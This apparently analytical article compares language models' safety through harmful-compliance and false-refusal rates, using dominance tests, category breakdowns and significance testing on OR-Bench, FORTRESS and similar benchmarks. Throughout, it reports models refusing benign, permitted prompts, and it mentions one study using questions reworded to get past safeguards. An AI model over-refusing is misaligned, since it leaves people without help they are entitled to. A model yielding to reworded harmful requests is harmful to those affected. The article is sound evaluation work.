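| Claude Sonnet 4 against 3.7 Sonnet | 24.37 against 38.01 | 5.04 against 4.45 | incomparable |
| GPT-4.1 mini against GPT-4o mini | 59.19 against 48.07 | 1.38 against 2.27 | incomparable |
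| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) against 1.5 Pro | 54.89 against 53.86 | 1.38 against 3.17 | incomparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) against March version | 61.68 against 54.89 | 1.58 against 1.38 | old dominates |
| GPT-4.1 against GPT-4o | 53.02 against 47.18 | 2.87 against 1.68 | old dominates |
| Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 70B | 44.79 against 44.18 | 2.18 against 1.09 | old dominates |

Only one of the nine new models dominates its predecessor, and three are dominated by their predecessors. Some of these results could easily change because they depend on small differences. Out of 500 benign prompts, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about one more than the March version. The two Llama models' harm scores differ by 0.6 points, and each score has a margin of error of more than 3 points. The harm scores of o4-mini and o3-mini are much further apart, but the two models differ by only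 two or three false refusals.

Neither Claude Sonnet 3.7 nor Sonnet 4 dominates the model it replaced. Between versions 3.5 and 3.7, false refusals fell by more than three-quarters, but the harm score almost tripled. Sonnet 4 reversed part of the rise in harm with only a small increase in false refusals, so it is incomparable with both earlier models.

OR-Bench tests three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each later release refuses fewer benign prompts but complies with more toxic ones, so none of the three dominates another. Between March and June 2023, for example, false refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 38.4%, while harmful compliance rose from 5.3% to 7.9%. By the formula above, d rose from about 1.4 to 1.7 over the same period. The June release may have been somewhat better at telling toxic prompts from benign ones, but the improvement only reduced false refusals.

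Al Hasan and Biswas's audit includes a case where better judgement does lead to dominance. The table gives their OR-Bench results for three generations of Qwen, with the values of d and c that the formula implies.

| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | False refusals (%) | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 4.30 | 0.85 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.33 | 2.91 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.80 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

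Qwen-2-7B gave much less harmful help than Qwen-1.5-7B but refused more than three times as many benign prompts, so the two are incomparable. Qwen-2.5-7B dominates both. On this reading, the models became better at telling prompts apart with each generation, but Qwen-2 was also more cautious, which hid its improvement from the dominance test. Qwen-2.5 returned to about the original cutoff, and the improvement then showed up on both rates. (Its lead over Qwen-2 on harm comes down to about one harmful answer against two, but its lead on false refusals is much clearer.)

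Neither of the two newer Llama models in the audit safety-dominates its predecessor. Llama-2-7B safety-dominates Llama-3-8B, which refused slightly more benign prompts and gave about two harmful answers, while Llama-2 gave none. Llama-3.1-8B cut false refusals from 11.12% to 3.67% but gave about one more harmful answer than Llama-3-8B, so it is incomparable with both.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal and compliance stay fairly stable within a model family, so one version is reasonably representative of the others. They base this mainly on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark. But the same families changed a good deal on OR-Bench, where harmful compliance fell by more than 90% between Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, and false refusals fell by about two-thirds between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. A company that chose a model for its error rates should therefore test the next version before switching.

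## Does an overall verdict hold within every harm category?

A harmful compliance rate averages over many kinds of request, so a model can have a lower rate than another if it does much better on sexual content but worse on violence. A charity that runs a helpline for teenagers may care far more about self-harm than about fraud, and the overall verdict could favour the model that is less safe on self-harm.

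Per-category dominance compares two models separately in every harm category. Let hⱼ(A) be model A's harmful compliance rate in category j and fⱼ(A) its false refusal rate there. The test comes in two strengths:

- In the weak version, A is no worse than B on either rate in any category, and better on at least one rate in at least one category.
- In the strong version, A has a strictly lower harmful compliance rate than B in every category, and a false refusal rate no higher than B's in any of them.

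The strong version is close to the strict frontier rule that Shan and colleagues use.

### From categories to overall rates

If two models answer the same prompts, dominance in every category implies overall dominance. Let wⱼ be the share of the harmful prompts that fall in category j. A model's overall harmful compliance rate is the sum of wⱼ × hⱼ over all categories, and the shares are the same for both models, so:

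h(B) − h(A) = sum of wⱼ × [hⱼ(B) − hⱼ(A)]

If A is no worse in any category, none of the brackets is negative, so h(A) ≤ h(B). If A is also better in at least one, h(A) < h(B). The same argument works for false refusals, using the category shares of the benign prompts. The weak version therefore implies Pareto dominance on the overall rates, and also safety dominance if A is better on harm in at least one category. The strong version always implies safety dominance.

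Checking each harm category can overturn an overall verdict but can't create one, so a tester needs to check only the pairs of models that the overall rates already rank.

The proof fails if the models answer different mixes of prompts. Suppose model A gives harmful help on 10% of weapons prompts and 1% of fraud prompts, while model B does so on 12% and 2%. If A gets 900 weapons prompts and 100 fraud prompts, it gives 91 harmful answers (9.1%). If B gets 100 weapons prompts and 900 fraud prompts, it gives 30 (3.0%). A is better in both categories but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

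Per-category dominance also gives a stronger guarantee about how bad a model's errors are overall, because it doesn't need the earlier assumption that all harmful answers are equally bad. When the weak version holds, A's errors are no worse overall than B's, even if the severity of a harmful answer and of a false refusal varies by category, and whatever mix of categories people send. The proof is the same subtraction as before, with a separate term for each category.

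### GPT-4 Turbo against two rivals

Cui and colleagues publish both error rates for each of OR-Bench's ten categories. They give percentages, but the counts can be recovered from them. For 25 of the 32 models, the compliance rate on hate prompts is a multiple of 1/61, so that category must contain 61 toxic prompts. The same reasoning gives 681 toxic prompts in total, and the recovered counts reproduce the published overall rates for the three models below.

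The rates of the other seven models, all newer, fit a slightly different set of 655 prompts. Because the proof requires identical prompts, the comparisons here use only the 25. (It also makes the earlier OR-Bench verdicts a little less secure where they compared a newer model with an older one.)

The table shows how many toxic prompts in each category three of the models complied with, as calculated from the published rates.

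| Category | Toxic prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 86 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Harassment | 77 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful | 34 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate | 61 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Illegal | 52 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 63 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sexual | 79 | 6 | 21 | 17 |
| Unethical | 64 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Violence | 73 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
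| All | 681 | 24 | 54 | 34 |

GPT-4 Turbo also refused fewer of the hard benign prompts than either rival in all ten categories. It is therefore no worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo in any of the 20 comparisons and passes the weak version. It fails the strong version because the two models tie on harm in three categories. In one of these, self-harm, both models score zero, which no model can improve on.

One more harmful answer from GPT-4 Turbo on illegal activity, self-harm or violence would overturn even the weak verdict. On benign prompts, the two models are closest in the hate category, where GPT-4 Turbo refused 11.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 12.6%, a difference of about one prompt.

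One model can dominate another overall without dominating it in every harm category. GPT-4 Turbo safety-dominates Llama 3 8B, with 24 harmful answers against 34 and a false refusal rate of 12.7% against 69.3%. But GPT-4 Turbo complied more often with prompts about hate (1.6% against 0.0%), illegal activity (3.8% against 1.9%) and violence (12.3% against 2.7%). The gaps on hate and illegal activity are one prompt each, so they are very weak evidence of a difference. The gap on violence is seven prompts out of 73.

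GPT-4 Turbo gave ten fewer harmful answers than Llama overall, but that lead depends on sexual content, where it gave 11 fewer. Without those prompts, GPT-4 Turbo would have 18 harmful answers and Llama 17, and the two models would be incomparable. Someone who thinks a harmful answer about violence is more than about 2.4 times as bad as any other would conclude that Llama did less harm on the full set, but might still choose GPT-4 Turbo because Llama refused more than five times as many of the hard benign prompts.

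### Why more categories leave fewer ordered pairs

Suppose two models are compared on d criteria, each model is equally likely to win on each criterion, and the results are independent. The chance that A wins on all of them is 1/2 multiplied by itself d times. B has the same chance, so the probability that one of them dominates is:

2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d)

With two criteria, the probability is one half. With eleven criteria, such as ten harm categories and one overall false refusal rate, it is 1 in 1,024. With all 20 of OR-Bench's category rates, it is 1 in 524,288.

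The formula comes from Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*. They add that positive correlation between criteria raises the probability and negative correlation lowers it. In the random optimisation problems they generated, fewer than 5% of solutions were undominated with two criteria, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

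The 25 older models in OR-Bench form 300 pairs, and 40 of those pairs show safety dominance on the overall rates. The next table, counted from Cui and colleagues' tables, gives the number of those 40 that still show dominance as the test becomes stricter.

| Requirement, in addition to overall safety dominance | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Harm no higher in any category | 11 |
| Harm and false refusals no higher in any category | 2 |
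| Harm strictly lower and false refusals no higher in every category | 0 |

Two pairs pass the weak version. GPT-4 Turbo dominates GPT-3.5 Turbo in one and Llama 3 70B in the other.

Two pairs out of 300 is still far more than the formula predicts for 20 independent criteria. A model that refuses many toxic prompts of one kind tends to refuse many of the other kinds, so the harm categories are positively correlated with each other, as are the benign categories. But refusing toxic prompts is negatively correlated with accepting benign ones, so even the two overall rates order only 40 pairs, instead of the 150 expected under independence.

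The frontier grows as dominance verdicts become rarer. It includes seven of the 25 models on the overall rates and 23 on the category rates, so a buyer who used the category frontier as a shortlist would have ruled out only two models.

### How the choice of categories changes the verdict

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can define categories such as "illegal" or "unethical" in a way that works for everyone. One of their toxic prompts asks how to manipulate financial records for personal gain without detection. They file it under illegal activity, but it would fit just as well under deception or unethical behaviour.

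When a category contains one or two errors, the verdict can depend on how prompts are sorted into categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges its hate and harassment tests because they overlapped. If Cui and colleagues did the same, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B would each have one harmful answer out of 138, and the gap between them on hate would disappear. By the proof above, merging categories can create a dominance verdict but never remove one, so a developer who wants to claim dominance in every category has a reason to use few categories.

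The card compares seven OpenAI models in eight harm categories. The comparison doesn't include false refusal rates, so it supports only the harm half of the test. By a count from the card's results, only two of the 21 pairs of models have one model that is at least as good as the other in all eight categories. Those pairs are GPT-5.2 over GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.1.

Three more pairs fail only because of gore. Two of them compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper models in that release. Terra and Luna each do at least as well as GPT-5.5 in the other seven categories, but on gore Terra avoids disallowed content 60.0% of the time and Luna 58.5%, against 80.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI uses this category for graphic content and tests requests for help with real violence separately. The gore result would matter to a children's publisher, though a company that sells accounting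 software might reasonably ignore it.

Adding a category can also change the overall rates. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of benign ones, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.27% and refused 0.71%. Each model did better on one measure, so the two are incomparable. Nearly all of the gap on harm comes from a newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of requests and Opus 4.6 on less than 5%. Under the old list of categories, the two models would have been nearly level on harm, and Mythos Preview would have come close to dominating Opus 4.6.

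### Dominance prompt by prompt

The most fine-grained version of the test treats every prompt as its own category. Model A then dominates model B if B makes every error A makes and at least one more. This verdict holds no matter how one sorts the prompts into categories, so it doesn't depend on whether a request about financial records counts as illegal or deceptive. It still depends on the choice of prompts.

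Prompt-by-prompt dominance is a strict requirement. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each complied with nine of OR-Bench's violence prompts, so GPT-4 Turbo could meet it only if both models complied with the same nine prompts.

Stanford's AIMS lab has released individual answers from 26 models to 300 prompts from Cui and colleagues' benchmark, half toxic and half benign. The lab counts an answer as correct if the model refuses a toxic prompt or answers a benign one. It identifies refusals by searching for stock phrases. A model that dominates another prompt by prompt must have more correct answers, so if two models have the same total, neither dominates the other. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 7B are tied at 231. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B are tied at 150, the score a program would get by refusing every prompt.

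On this smaller set, GPT-4 Turbo made 41 errors and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo made 50. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore can't dominate GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo dominates GPT-3.5 Turbo only if GPT-3.5 Turbo made all 41 of the same errors, and the totals aren't enough to tell whether it did.

The lab has similar data for 81 models on the 450 prompts in XSTest, a benchmark by Röttger and colleagues. It fits a Rasch model to these answers. This formula from educational testing gives each language model one ability score and each prompt one difficulty score, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between those scores. If the formula held exactly, a language model with higher ability would have a better chance on every prompt, so all 81 would fall into a single order.

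Given one correct and one incorrect answer that it wasn't fitted to, the formula assigns the correct one a higher chance of being correct about 90% of the time. But part of that success could come from capturing which prompts are hard for every model. A single ability score also can't represent a cautious model that does well on unsafe prompts and badly on safe ones, which is the pattern a dominance test is meant to detect.

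Chance can also hide the fact that one model is better on every prompt. Suppose model A has a 99% chance of handling each of 450 prompts correctly, model B has a 95% chance, and all answers are independent. On average, A will still get about four prompts wrong that B gets right, and the chance that there are no such prompts is only about 1.4%. With one answer per prompt, the test would therefore usually fail to detect that a model is better on every prompt. The comparison is more useful for listing the prompts that an old version of a model handled correctly and its replacement did not, so that a developer can read them.

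### Differences between demographic groups

Categories can also describe the people a prompt is about. Al Hasan and Biswas break down their results on ToxiGen, the hate speech benchmark, by 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with mental disabilities. Each group has about 15,000 to 21,000 prompts, and about half of all prompts are toxic.

They conclude that models protect racial and religious groups well but consistently fail to block attacks on disabled people. Their table of harmful compliance rates supports this for only one model, Airavata, which gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate of 4.22%. No other model has its highest rate on either of the two disability groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B has its two lowest rates on those groups (0.05% and 0.08%) and its highest on prompts about Jewish people (0.59%). Jais-7B and Silma-9B,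 both developed for the Middle East, had their highest rates on prompts about women.

The evidence that protection varies between groups is stronger and also covers false refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% of all benign prompts. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

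Al Hasan and Biswas also report a "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap" for each group and describe a positive gap as over-protection. The gap is a model's refusal rate on prompts about a group minus the rate it would have if those prompts had the same mix of toxic and benign as the whole benchmark. It can therefore be positive because a group has more toxic prompts than average, even if the model treats every group alike. The largest gap for Llama-3-8B, 1.16 percentage points for physical disability, is not evidence that the model is too protective of that group.

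The harm rates by group are enough to test the harmful-compliance half of dominance, but not the false-refusal half. On ToxiGen as a whole, Qwen-2.5-7B safety-dominates Llama-3-8B, with 0.01% harmful compliance against 0.05% and 3.32% false refusals against 17.08%. Qwen's harm rate is no higher than Llama's for 12 of the 13 groups. The exception is prompts about Mexicans, where Qwen's rate is 0.02% and Llama's is 0.00%. That group has roughly 10,000 toxic prompts, so the difference is about two answers. When errors are this rare, even large categories don't make the test robust.

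Comparisons with a much worse model are more consistent across groups. Of the 21 other models in the table, 19 have a strictly lower harmful compliance rate than Airavata for every group, and all 19 also refused fewer benign prompts overall.

### When a breakdown is worth having

An average can hide a severe weakness, which is the best reason to look at categories. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers rated by clinicians, finds that models with good average scores still had serious failures, concentrated in particular specialties. A hospital that chose the model with the best average could end up using it in a department where it is dangerous. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which uses Chinese questions reworded to get past safeguards, similarly finds that the ranking of models changed from one risk category to the next.

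An average can also hide changes in individual categories that cancel out. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in a sample of real GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI forecast about the same number of policy violations on average. But violations involving sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unacceptable responses on mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

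Breakdowns by category are less informative when the category names are vague. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, the category with the highest average rate of unsafe answers, at 23.59%, is called "Other". The OR-Bench counts show that a test requiring dominance in every category usually can't order the models, often because of a single prompt.

As a compromise, a buyer could keep the overall test and also require the dominant model to be no worse in the gravest categories, such as violence and self-harm. Of the 40 dominance verdicts among the older OR-Bench models, 26 meet that condition for these two categories, compared with 11 when it covers harm in all ten. GPT-4 Turbo still dominates GPT-3.5 Turbo under the two-category condition, but not Llama 3 8B, because it gave seven more answers about violence than Llama did. The buyer should choose the grave categories before seeing the results, since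 almost any verdict can be kept by leaving out the category where the dominant model does worse.

Another option is to allow small losses. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations, although Astra did slightly worse on hateful image prompts. OpenAI considers that difference too small to be statistically significant. Readers can check such a claim if the allowed margin is stated. With a margin of one prompt per category, GPT-4 Turbo would pass against Llama 3 8B on hate and illegal activity but still fail on violence.

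Dominance is no longer transitive if it allows a margin, because small losses add up. With a margin of one prompt, model A can dominate B despite being one prompt worse on violence, and B can dominate C in the same way, but A is then two prompts worse than C and doesn't dominate it. Dominance still can't form a cycle if the dominant model must also have a strictly lower overall harm rate.

Buyers also need a limit that doesn't depend on which models are being compared. GPT-4 Turbo passes the weak version against GPT-3.5 Turbo even though both complied with 12.3% of the violence prompts. A buyer who sets a ceiling of 10% for violence would reject both. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) adds a related safeguard, which is to count critical outcomes separately from the average score. It compares two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios in four groups. Borealis has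 the higher average score at every size, leads on most of the group scores and usually has fewer critical outcomes. These results fall short of dominance in every group, but a buyer can use them to see which risks account for the lead and what to check before relying on it.

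## How large must the differences be before a verdict can be trusted?

In the May 2026 audit, Qwen-2.5-7B safety-dominates Llama-3-8B on the OR-Bench prompts. But only about 650 of those prompts were toxic, so the harm rates of 0.16% for Qwen and 0.30% for Llama amount to roughly one harmful response against two. One more harmful response from Qwen would have tied the models on harm, and two more would have made them incomparable.

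The verdict is much more secure on false refusals than on harm. Al Hasan and Biswas give 95% confidence intervals, ranges calculated so that about 95 in 100 of them contain the true rate. The intervals for false refusals are 0.80% ± 0.06 for Qwen and 11.12% ± 0.22 for Llama. The intervals for harm are 0.16% ± 0.31 for Qwen and 0.30% ± 0.42 for Llama. The two harm intervals largely overlap, and both extend below zero, although a rate can't be negative.

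The prompts in a benchmark are only a sample of those that testers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. A model's true rate is the one it would have on the whole pool. (Grading mistakes are a separate problem, and adding prompts doesn't remove them.)

### Counting only the prompts where the models differ

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 harmful prompts, with these results.

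| | B gives harmful help | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A gives harmful help | 40 | 10 |
| A doesn't | 30 | 920 |

Model A has a harmful compliance rate of 5% and model B a rate of 7%. The models behaved the same way on 960 of 1,000 prompts, so those prompts give no reason to prefer either one. McNemar's test uses only the other 40. If the true rates were equal, each of the 40 would be as likely to count against A as against B. Thirty of them count against B. A fair coin gives 30 or more heads in 40 tosses about 0.1% of the time, which is the p-value. This is below the common threshold of 2.5% for a claim in one direction, which corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes zero.

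Ignoring the pairing would waste much of this evidence. If each model had answered its own separate set of 1,000 prompts, the difference would be 2 ± 2.1 percentage points, which includes zero. With the same prompts it is 2 ± 1.2. The interval is narrower because a prompt that gets harmful help from one model often gets it from the other too, so an unusually hard set of prompts raises both rates together. Miller gives a formula for readers who have only the two published standard errors (the standard error is about half the margin in a 95% interval):

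SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. A higher r gives a smaller standard error.

Qwen and Llama differ on too few prompts for the test to tell which is safer. If Qwen's one harmful answer was to a prompt that Llama also answered harmfully, the models differ on a single prompt, which counts against Llama. Otherwise, they differ on three, two against Llama and one against Qwen. The p-value is 50% in both cases. To get it below 2.5%, the models would have to differ on at least six prompts, and with exactly six, all would have to count against Llama.

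Published totals are sometimes enough to support a verdict even when nobody has released the individual answers. On OR-Bench's 681 toxic prompts, GPT-4 Turbo gave 24 harmful answers and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 54. The least favourable case for GPT-4 Turbo is that no prompt drew a harmful answer from both models. Even then, the split is 24 against 54 and the p-value is below 0.1%. Llama 3 8B gave 34 harmful answers. The counts in each category show that it and GPT-4 Turbo can have given harmful answers to at most 15 of the same prompts, which would leave a split of 9 against 19 and a p-value of 4.4%. With less overlap, the p-value is higher. So the published rates show dominance over Llama 3 8B, but the evidence falls short of the threshold.

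### Why "refuses no more" needs a margin

With enough prompts, a tester can show any real reduction in harm. The other half of a dominance claim, that A refuses no more benign prompts than B, is harder to show.

Suppose models A and B have exactly the same true rate of false refusals. Whatever the number of prompts, A will falsely refuse slightly more of them than B in about half of all samples. The confidence interval for the difference narrows as the sample grows, but it will nearly always include some small increase. A test that requires ruling out every increase will therefore pass only 2.5% of the time, even though A's true rate is no higher than B's.

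Finding no significant difference also isn't enough. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials*, warn that a negative result in an ordinary test doesn't prove two treatments equivalent. A test on only ten prompts, for example, could easily find no significant difference between two models even if the new one refuses more often than the old one.

Medical researchers deal with this by choosing a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will treat as unimportant. With a margin of one percentage point, A passes if the whole interval for its increase in false refusals lies below one point. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose one large enough for almost any result to pass.

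With a margin, dominance no longer guarantees that A is at least as good as B under every weighting of harm and false refusals. Suppose A's harm rate is lower by at least g points and its false refusal rate is higher by at most m points. A's weighted sum of the two rates is then certain to be no higher than B's only if harm gets at least m/g times the weight of false refusals. If harm falls by at least two points and the margin is one, the verdict holds for anyone who gives harm at least half the weight of false refusals, a condition most people would accept.

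A margin should also suit the rates being compared. One percentage point is reasonable when models refuse 5% of benign prompts. It would be far too wide for Anthropic's recent models, which refuse well under 1%, because a model could triple its false refusals and still pass.

*Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* similarly recommends testing for superiority where the existing test performs poorly, and for non-inferiority only on measures where it already does very well. Otherwise, small losses could add up from one test to the next. A developer of language models can prevent this by comparing every release with the same older model.

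### Why each half can use the ordinary threshold

A dominance claim now has two tests, but neither needs the stricter threshold normally used when running several tests, because the claim must pass both. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) illustrates this with upholstery fabric, which must be strong, colourfast and fire resistant. The buyer tests each property at the ordinary significance level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

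If the dominance claim is false, at least one half of it is false, and the test of that half passes wrongly at most 2.5% of the time. A dominance verdict requires both tests to pass, which can't happen more often than that one test passes, so the chance of a false verdict is also at most 2.5%. This holds even if the two tests aren't independent. Statisticians call a procedure that requires every test to pass an intersection-union test.

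Berger also shows that, under mild conditions, the test can't safely be relaxed. The worst case is a product that only just fails one standard and easily meets all the others. For language models, that would be a model that does far less harm than its rival but whose false refusals exceed the rival's by exactly the margin. It would pass the harm test nearly every time, so only the refusal test could prevent a false verdict.

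If a claim needs only one of its parts to pass, however, each test needs a stricter significance level, because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck (Berger and Senn, 2014, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*).

Researchers use the same design for diagnostic tests, which also have two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of ill people that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears. *Compbdt*, a paper on software for such comparisons, names McNemar's test as a traditional way to compare two tests given to the same patients. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a study in which researchers set a margin of five percentage points in advance for both sensitivity and specificity. If the AI system passed, they planned to test whether it was better, which needs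 no further correction.

Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, get the threshold wrong by multiplying the levels of the two tests, so that an overall level of 5% would allow about 22% for each. This is correct only if both halves of the claim are false. In their example, two scans for a throat cancer each detected eight of 11 patients, including three that the other missed. Using two of their four methods, they nevertheless conclude that neither sensitivity nor specificity is worse by more than one percentage point. Berger's rule requires sensitivity to pass on its own, and with three cases against three its p-value is about 48%.

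### Dominance, incomparability and undetermined pairs

With two tests and a margin, a comparison can have three outcomes. Let A be the model with the lower measured harm rate.

- **Dominance:** the data show that A has less harm, and that any increase in its false refusals is smaller than the margin.
- **Demonstrated incomparability:** the data show that A has less harm, and that its false refusals are higher by more than the margin.
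- **Undetermined:** the data show neither.

Two models may go unranked because testing found them incomparable, a result that more testing of the same kind is unlikely to change. A pair may also be undetermined, meaning there isn't enough evidence yet and more prompts may settle it. Jansen and colleagues leave classifiers unranked for both reasons, but a buyer needs to know which one applies.

FORTRESS can be used to try this out, because Knight and colleagues' leaderboard includes intervals for its harm scores. It has none for false refusals, so those in the table below are calculated from the percentages. The leaderboard describes a set of 500 benign prompts, but most of the published false-refusal rates aren't multiples of 0.2%, as any share of 500 would be. They fit about 1,010 prompts, so a gap of 0.2 points is about two refusals. Each difference is the first model's score minus the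 second's, the margin is one point, and the intervals don't account for pairing.

| Models compared | Difference in harm score | Difference in false refusals (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) and o3-mini | −5.29 ± 4.53 | −3.76 ± 1.65 | dominance |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −25.05 ± 4.13 | +16.62 ± 2.82 | incomparable |
| o4-mini and o3-mini | −8.56 ± 4.50 | −0.51 ± 1.97 | undetermined |
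| Claude 4 Opus with and without thinking | −2.85 ± 4.48 | −0.63 ± 1.28 | undetermined |

Claude 4 Opus has a harm score of 24.76 ± 3.11 with thinking and 27.61 ± 3.22 without. The thinking version passes on false refusals because the interval excludes an increase of more than 0.65 points. It fails on harm, but it might pass if the individual answers were available. By Miller's formula, it would pass if the correlation between the two sets of scores were above about 0.6, which is plausible for two modes of one model.

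The leaderboard ranks these two versions fourth and sixth even though their intervals overlap, so their different ranks do not establish a difference between them. Knight and colleagues' ranks fit a rule in which a model's rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies below its own. Three models meet that condition for the thinking version and five for the other.

The verdict that o4-mini dominates o3-mini fails on false refusals. O4-mini's lower harm score is well established, but its false refusal rate could be up to 1.46 points higher than o3-mini's. The FORTRESS paper by Knight and colleagues, which uses the 500 public prompts, reports false refusal rates of 5.8% for o4-mini and 5.0% for o3-mini. Neither model dominates the other on those scores, although o4-mini dominates on the leaderboard's.

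The same calculation for all 325 pairs on the leaderboard shows dominance in 40 and incomparability in 138, and leaves 147 undetermined. All 40 are among the 67 pairs that show dominance on the scores alone, so the other 27 are unproven. Analyzing the individual prompts would probably settle some of the undetermined pairs.

### When a model makes no errors

Al Hasan and Biswas give five models a harmful compliance rate of 0.00% ± 0.00 on OR-Bench. Taken literally, this means the models would never give harmful help, however many toxic prompts they received. The usual formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero whenever the measured rate p is zero, regardless of the number of prompts n.

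A better method is to find the highest true error rate that would still give zero errors at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 650 prompts, that is 0.46%. A model with no harmful answers in this test could therefore have a higher true rate than the 0.30% measured for Llama-3-8B.

McNemar's test still works when one model gives no harmful answers. The difference is then statistically significant if the other model gives at least six. Of the 15 models in the audit that Qwen-2.5-32B safety-dominates, four gave only about one to three harmful answers each, so its lead over them is unproven. Its lead over the other 11 is significant, though only barely for Bllossom-8B, which gave about six.

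Approximate formulas can also fail when counts are small but not zero. Shan, Amei and Young calculated that with 20 people in each group and margins of five points, the standard approximation produced false positives 12.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Exact methods, which add up the probabilities of all possible tables, avoid this.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, found that refusals were inconsistent from run to run. Repeating each prompt several times reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt cut the variance (the square of the standard error)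 by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also mustn't count as separate prompts. Weidener and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt in RefusalBench, which gives 235 answers per model from only 47 benign prompts. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, treating all 235 as independent would make the standard error less than half its proper size. Averaging the five answers to each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 47 averages corrects this. Even without this correction, some RefusalBench verdicts are weak. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro are incomparable on the dual-use prompts only because one made ten false refusals and the other nine.

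Al Hasan and Biswas removed the randomness by having each model always choose its most likely next word. This makes results reproducible, but Miller advises against doing it to reduce noise because it changes the behaviour being measured. A model that refuses a prompt 60% of the time in normal use would refuse it every time under this setting.

Different prompts can be related too. OR-Bench's benign prompts include up to five rewrites of the same toxic seed, and Anthropic's tests cover the same policy areas in seven languages. A model that refuses one rewrite is more likely to refuse the others, so five rewrites provide less evidence than five unrelated prompts. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the usual one for a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and three times the usual one for questions grouped by reading passage.

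Analysts can correct for this by treating each group of related prompts as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does so by resampling each question with all its paraphrases. The paper also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If they are 50% too small, every interval should be twice as wide. Qwen's lead over Llama on false refusals would easily hold with intervals that wide, but many of the FORTRESS verdicts would not.

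The same paper describes how to check the whole procedure by comparing two samples of answers from one model. Any difference between the samples is due to chance, so a method that often reports a real difference is faulty.

### Testing hundreds of pairs

A threshold of 2.5% suits one claim chosen in advance. A leaderboard with 26 models has 325 pairs, and someone who checks them all for dominance will find some that passed by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. Ordinary tests found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%.

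The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It lowered the error rate in the simulation to about 4%. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from a knowledge test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed the corrected threshold under a second, equally defensible method.

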